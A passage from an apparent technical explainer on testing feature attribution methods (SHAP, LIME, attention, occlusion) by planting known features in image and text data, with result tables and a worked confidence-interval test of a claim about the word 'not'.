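On ordinary data, nobody knows which features a model should have highlighted. Zhou and colleagues create a known answer by changing the data. They first replace every label by a coin toss, so that nothing in the original inputs predicts it. They then add a feature that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on the images labelled positive, and train a model. Without the watermark, the expected accuracy is 50%, so a model that reaches 95% on a large test set has to be using it. If they keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, a model that ignores the planted feature can expect an accuracy of at most

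$$\max(r, 1 - r)$$

For images, they trained 100 classifiers to tell similar bird species apart after adding a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue to some of the photos. In the 70 classifiers that reached 95% accuracy, almost all the attribution should have fallen on the altered region. SHAP did best, but on average it placed only 69% there, and the region covered 40% of the image. The methods often found a watermark more easily than its absence, though both were equally informative about the label.

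The experiment on text tested attention by changing every article in beer reviews to "the" if the new label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. The model reached 97% accuracy, so it had to rely on the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, or 10.3% on average over 11 training runs. Anyone who interpreted attention weights as importance would have missed the only words that mattered. The network may have got information about the articles from the vectors of neighbouring words. In that case, the weights would be correct as evidence, but interpreting them as the importance of each word would be wrong.

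Zhou and Shah planted features in film reviews in several ways. The table shows what share of the n planted words each method ranked in its top n.

| Method | One inserted word | An inserted phrase or sentence | Common words replaced throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
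| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Search for the best deletion and insertion values | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Random ranking | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Occlusion found a single inserted word every time but was the weakest real method when the signal was spread over many words. About a quarter of the words carried the same signal, so removing any one of them probably changed little. Passing a test with one kind of planted feature therefore doesn't show that a method will pass with another.

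A method can't search for the best result on this test, as it can on deletion, because the right answer depends on how the researchers built the data, which the method has no access to. But the test covers only features that someone can plant. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before developers use a method to look for unknown faults in a model, they train a model with a known fault of a similar kind and check that the method finds it.

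Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a subtler feature without changing the labels. They trained GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. These names appeared in only 0.3% of the reviews. Since the model could also have learned from the rest of the text, they had to check that it used the names. Inserting the "negative" name into positive reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "positive" name into negative reviews cut it from 70% to 33%.

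They then compared the scores of the "negative" actor's name with those of random names in the same positions. LIME and their own method both separated the two better than Integrated Gradients did. Their method multiplies each attention weight by the evidence for a label at that position, which avoids the mistake in the 0.9 and 0.1 example. They used the absolute size of the scores, so the result shows that the methods could detect the name, but not whether they got the direction of its effect right.

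### Testing the claim itself

Before computing any attribution scores, Eshuijs and colleagues had shown from accuracy figures that the model used the names. Any claim specific enough to describe an experiment can likewise be tested directly on the model's behaviour. Such a test is a form of the repeated querying that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

Suppose a developer looks at heat maps of twenty reviews and notices that "not" usually has a large negative score when it comes before a positive adjective. From this, the developer claims that removing "not" before a positive adjective raises the positive probability by at least 0.2 in 90% of reviews.

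To test it, the developer draws 500 held-out reviews at random from those that contain such a phrase, and runs the model on each with and without "not". The probability rises by at least 0.2 in 430 of them, or 86%. The 95% interval is

$$0.86 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{500}} \approx 0.86 \pm 0.03$$

or about 83% to 89%. The claim fails as stated, because 90% lies above the interval. A claim of 80% stands, because 80% lies below it. The test doesn't settle a claim of 85%. If the developer had used only 50 reviews and found the effect in 43, the interval would have run from about 76% to 96%, too wide to decide between 80% and 90%.

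The scores helped the developer choose the hypothesis, but the test didn't use them. It needed only 1,000 runs of the model and would have given the same result if the hypothesis had come from a grammar book. The developer would still have had to interpret an ExSum rule about the scores of "not".

Scores could be useful again for studying the 70 exceptions. In "not good, just awful", for example, "awful" may keep the review negative even without "not". In other reviews, the positive probability may already be above 0.8, so it can't rise by 0.2. The developer might then limit the claim to reviews that the model classifies as negative and that contain no other strongly negative word. The developer would need new reviews to test this narrower claim, because it was based on the exceptions.

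A direct test can only check a claim that someone has thought of. Zhou and colleagues point out that developers turn to attribution because they can't anticipate every artefact in a dataset. The test also supports only the claim it was designed for. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compared the SHAP scores of a network's internal features with the measured effects of changing those features. In the linear version of the experiment, the size of the scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects, but the signs of the scores did not significantly indicate the direction of the effects (-0.05). A researcher who had tested only size might have assumed that the signs were informative too.

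### When removal leaves unnatural text

Removing a word can produce text that nobody would write. *XU-RS* (2026) explains that the change in output may then reflect the model's reaction to an unfamiliar input instead of the word's importance in ordinary text. This problem affects occlusion scores as well as deletion, insertion and direct tests.

Unnatural inputs are a particular problem for the insertion test, because it begins with an empty input. For images, Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still very unlike real photographs, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from steps at which the image was still a fairly normal input for the network. They also compared ways of filling in the missing pixels and found that the replacements that removed the most information also produced the least natural images. With most replacements,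 the classifier confidently assigned a class even to an image made up entirely of the replacement.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* counts attribution scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, and only if the model's training included inputs changed in that way. Masked diffusion models meet the second condition when the change is masking. The effect of masking a word therefore can't be explained as a reaction to unfamiliar input, but masking a word is still a different change from replacing it with another word.

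In the invented case, deleting "not" from "the food was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence, but deleting it from "not only good but cheap" leaves a strange one and removes a "not" that wasn't a negation. The developer could exclude such phrases before the test, provided the claim excludes them too. Deleting "the" from the same reviews would also be a useful control. If that raised the positive probability by 0.2 in only 2% of cases, damaged grammar would be an unlikely explanation for the 86%.

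Natural replacements avoid much of the problem, as when Eshuijs and colleagues swapped one actor's name for another. But a replacement adds its own meaning. Changing "not good" to "really good" removes the negation and adds emphasis, so it may raise the probability more than deleting "not" does. If the effect reached 0.2 in 90% of reviews when "not" was replaced with "really" and in 86% when it was deleted, both figures would be correct, so the developer would need to name the replacement in the claim.
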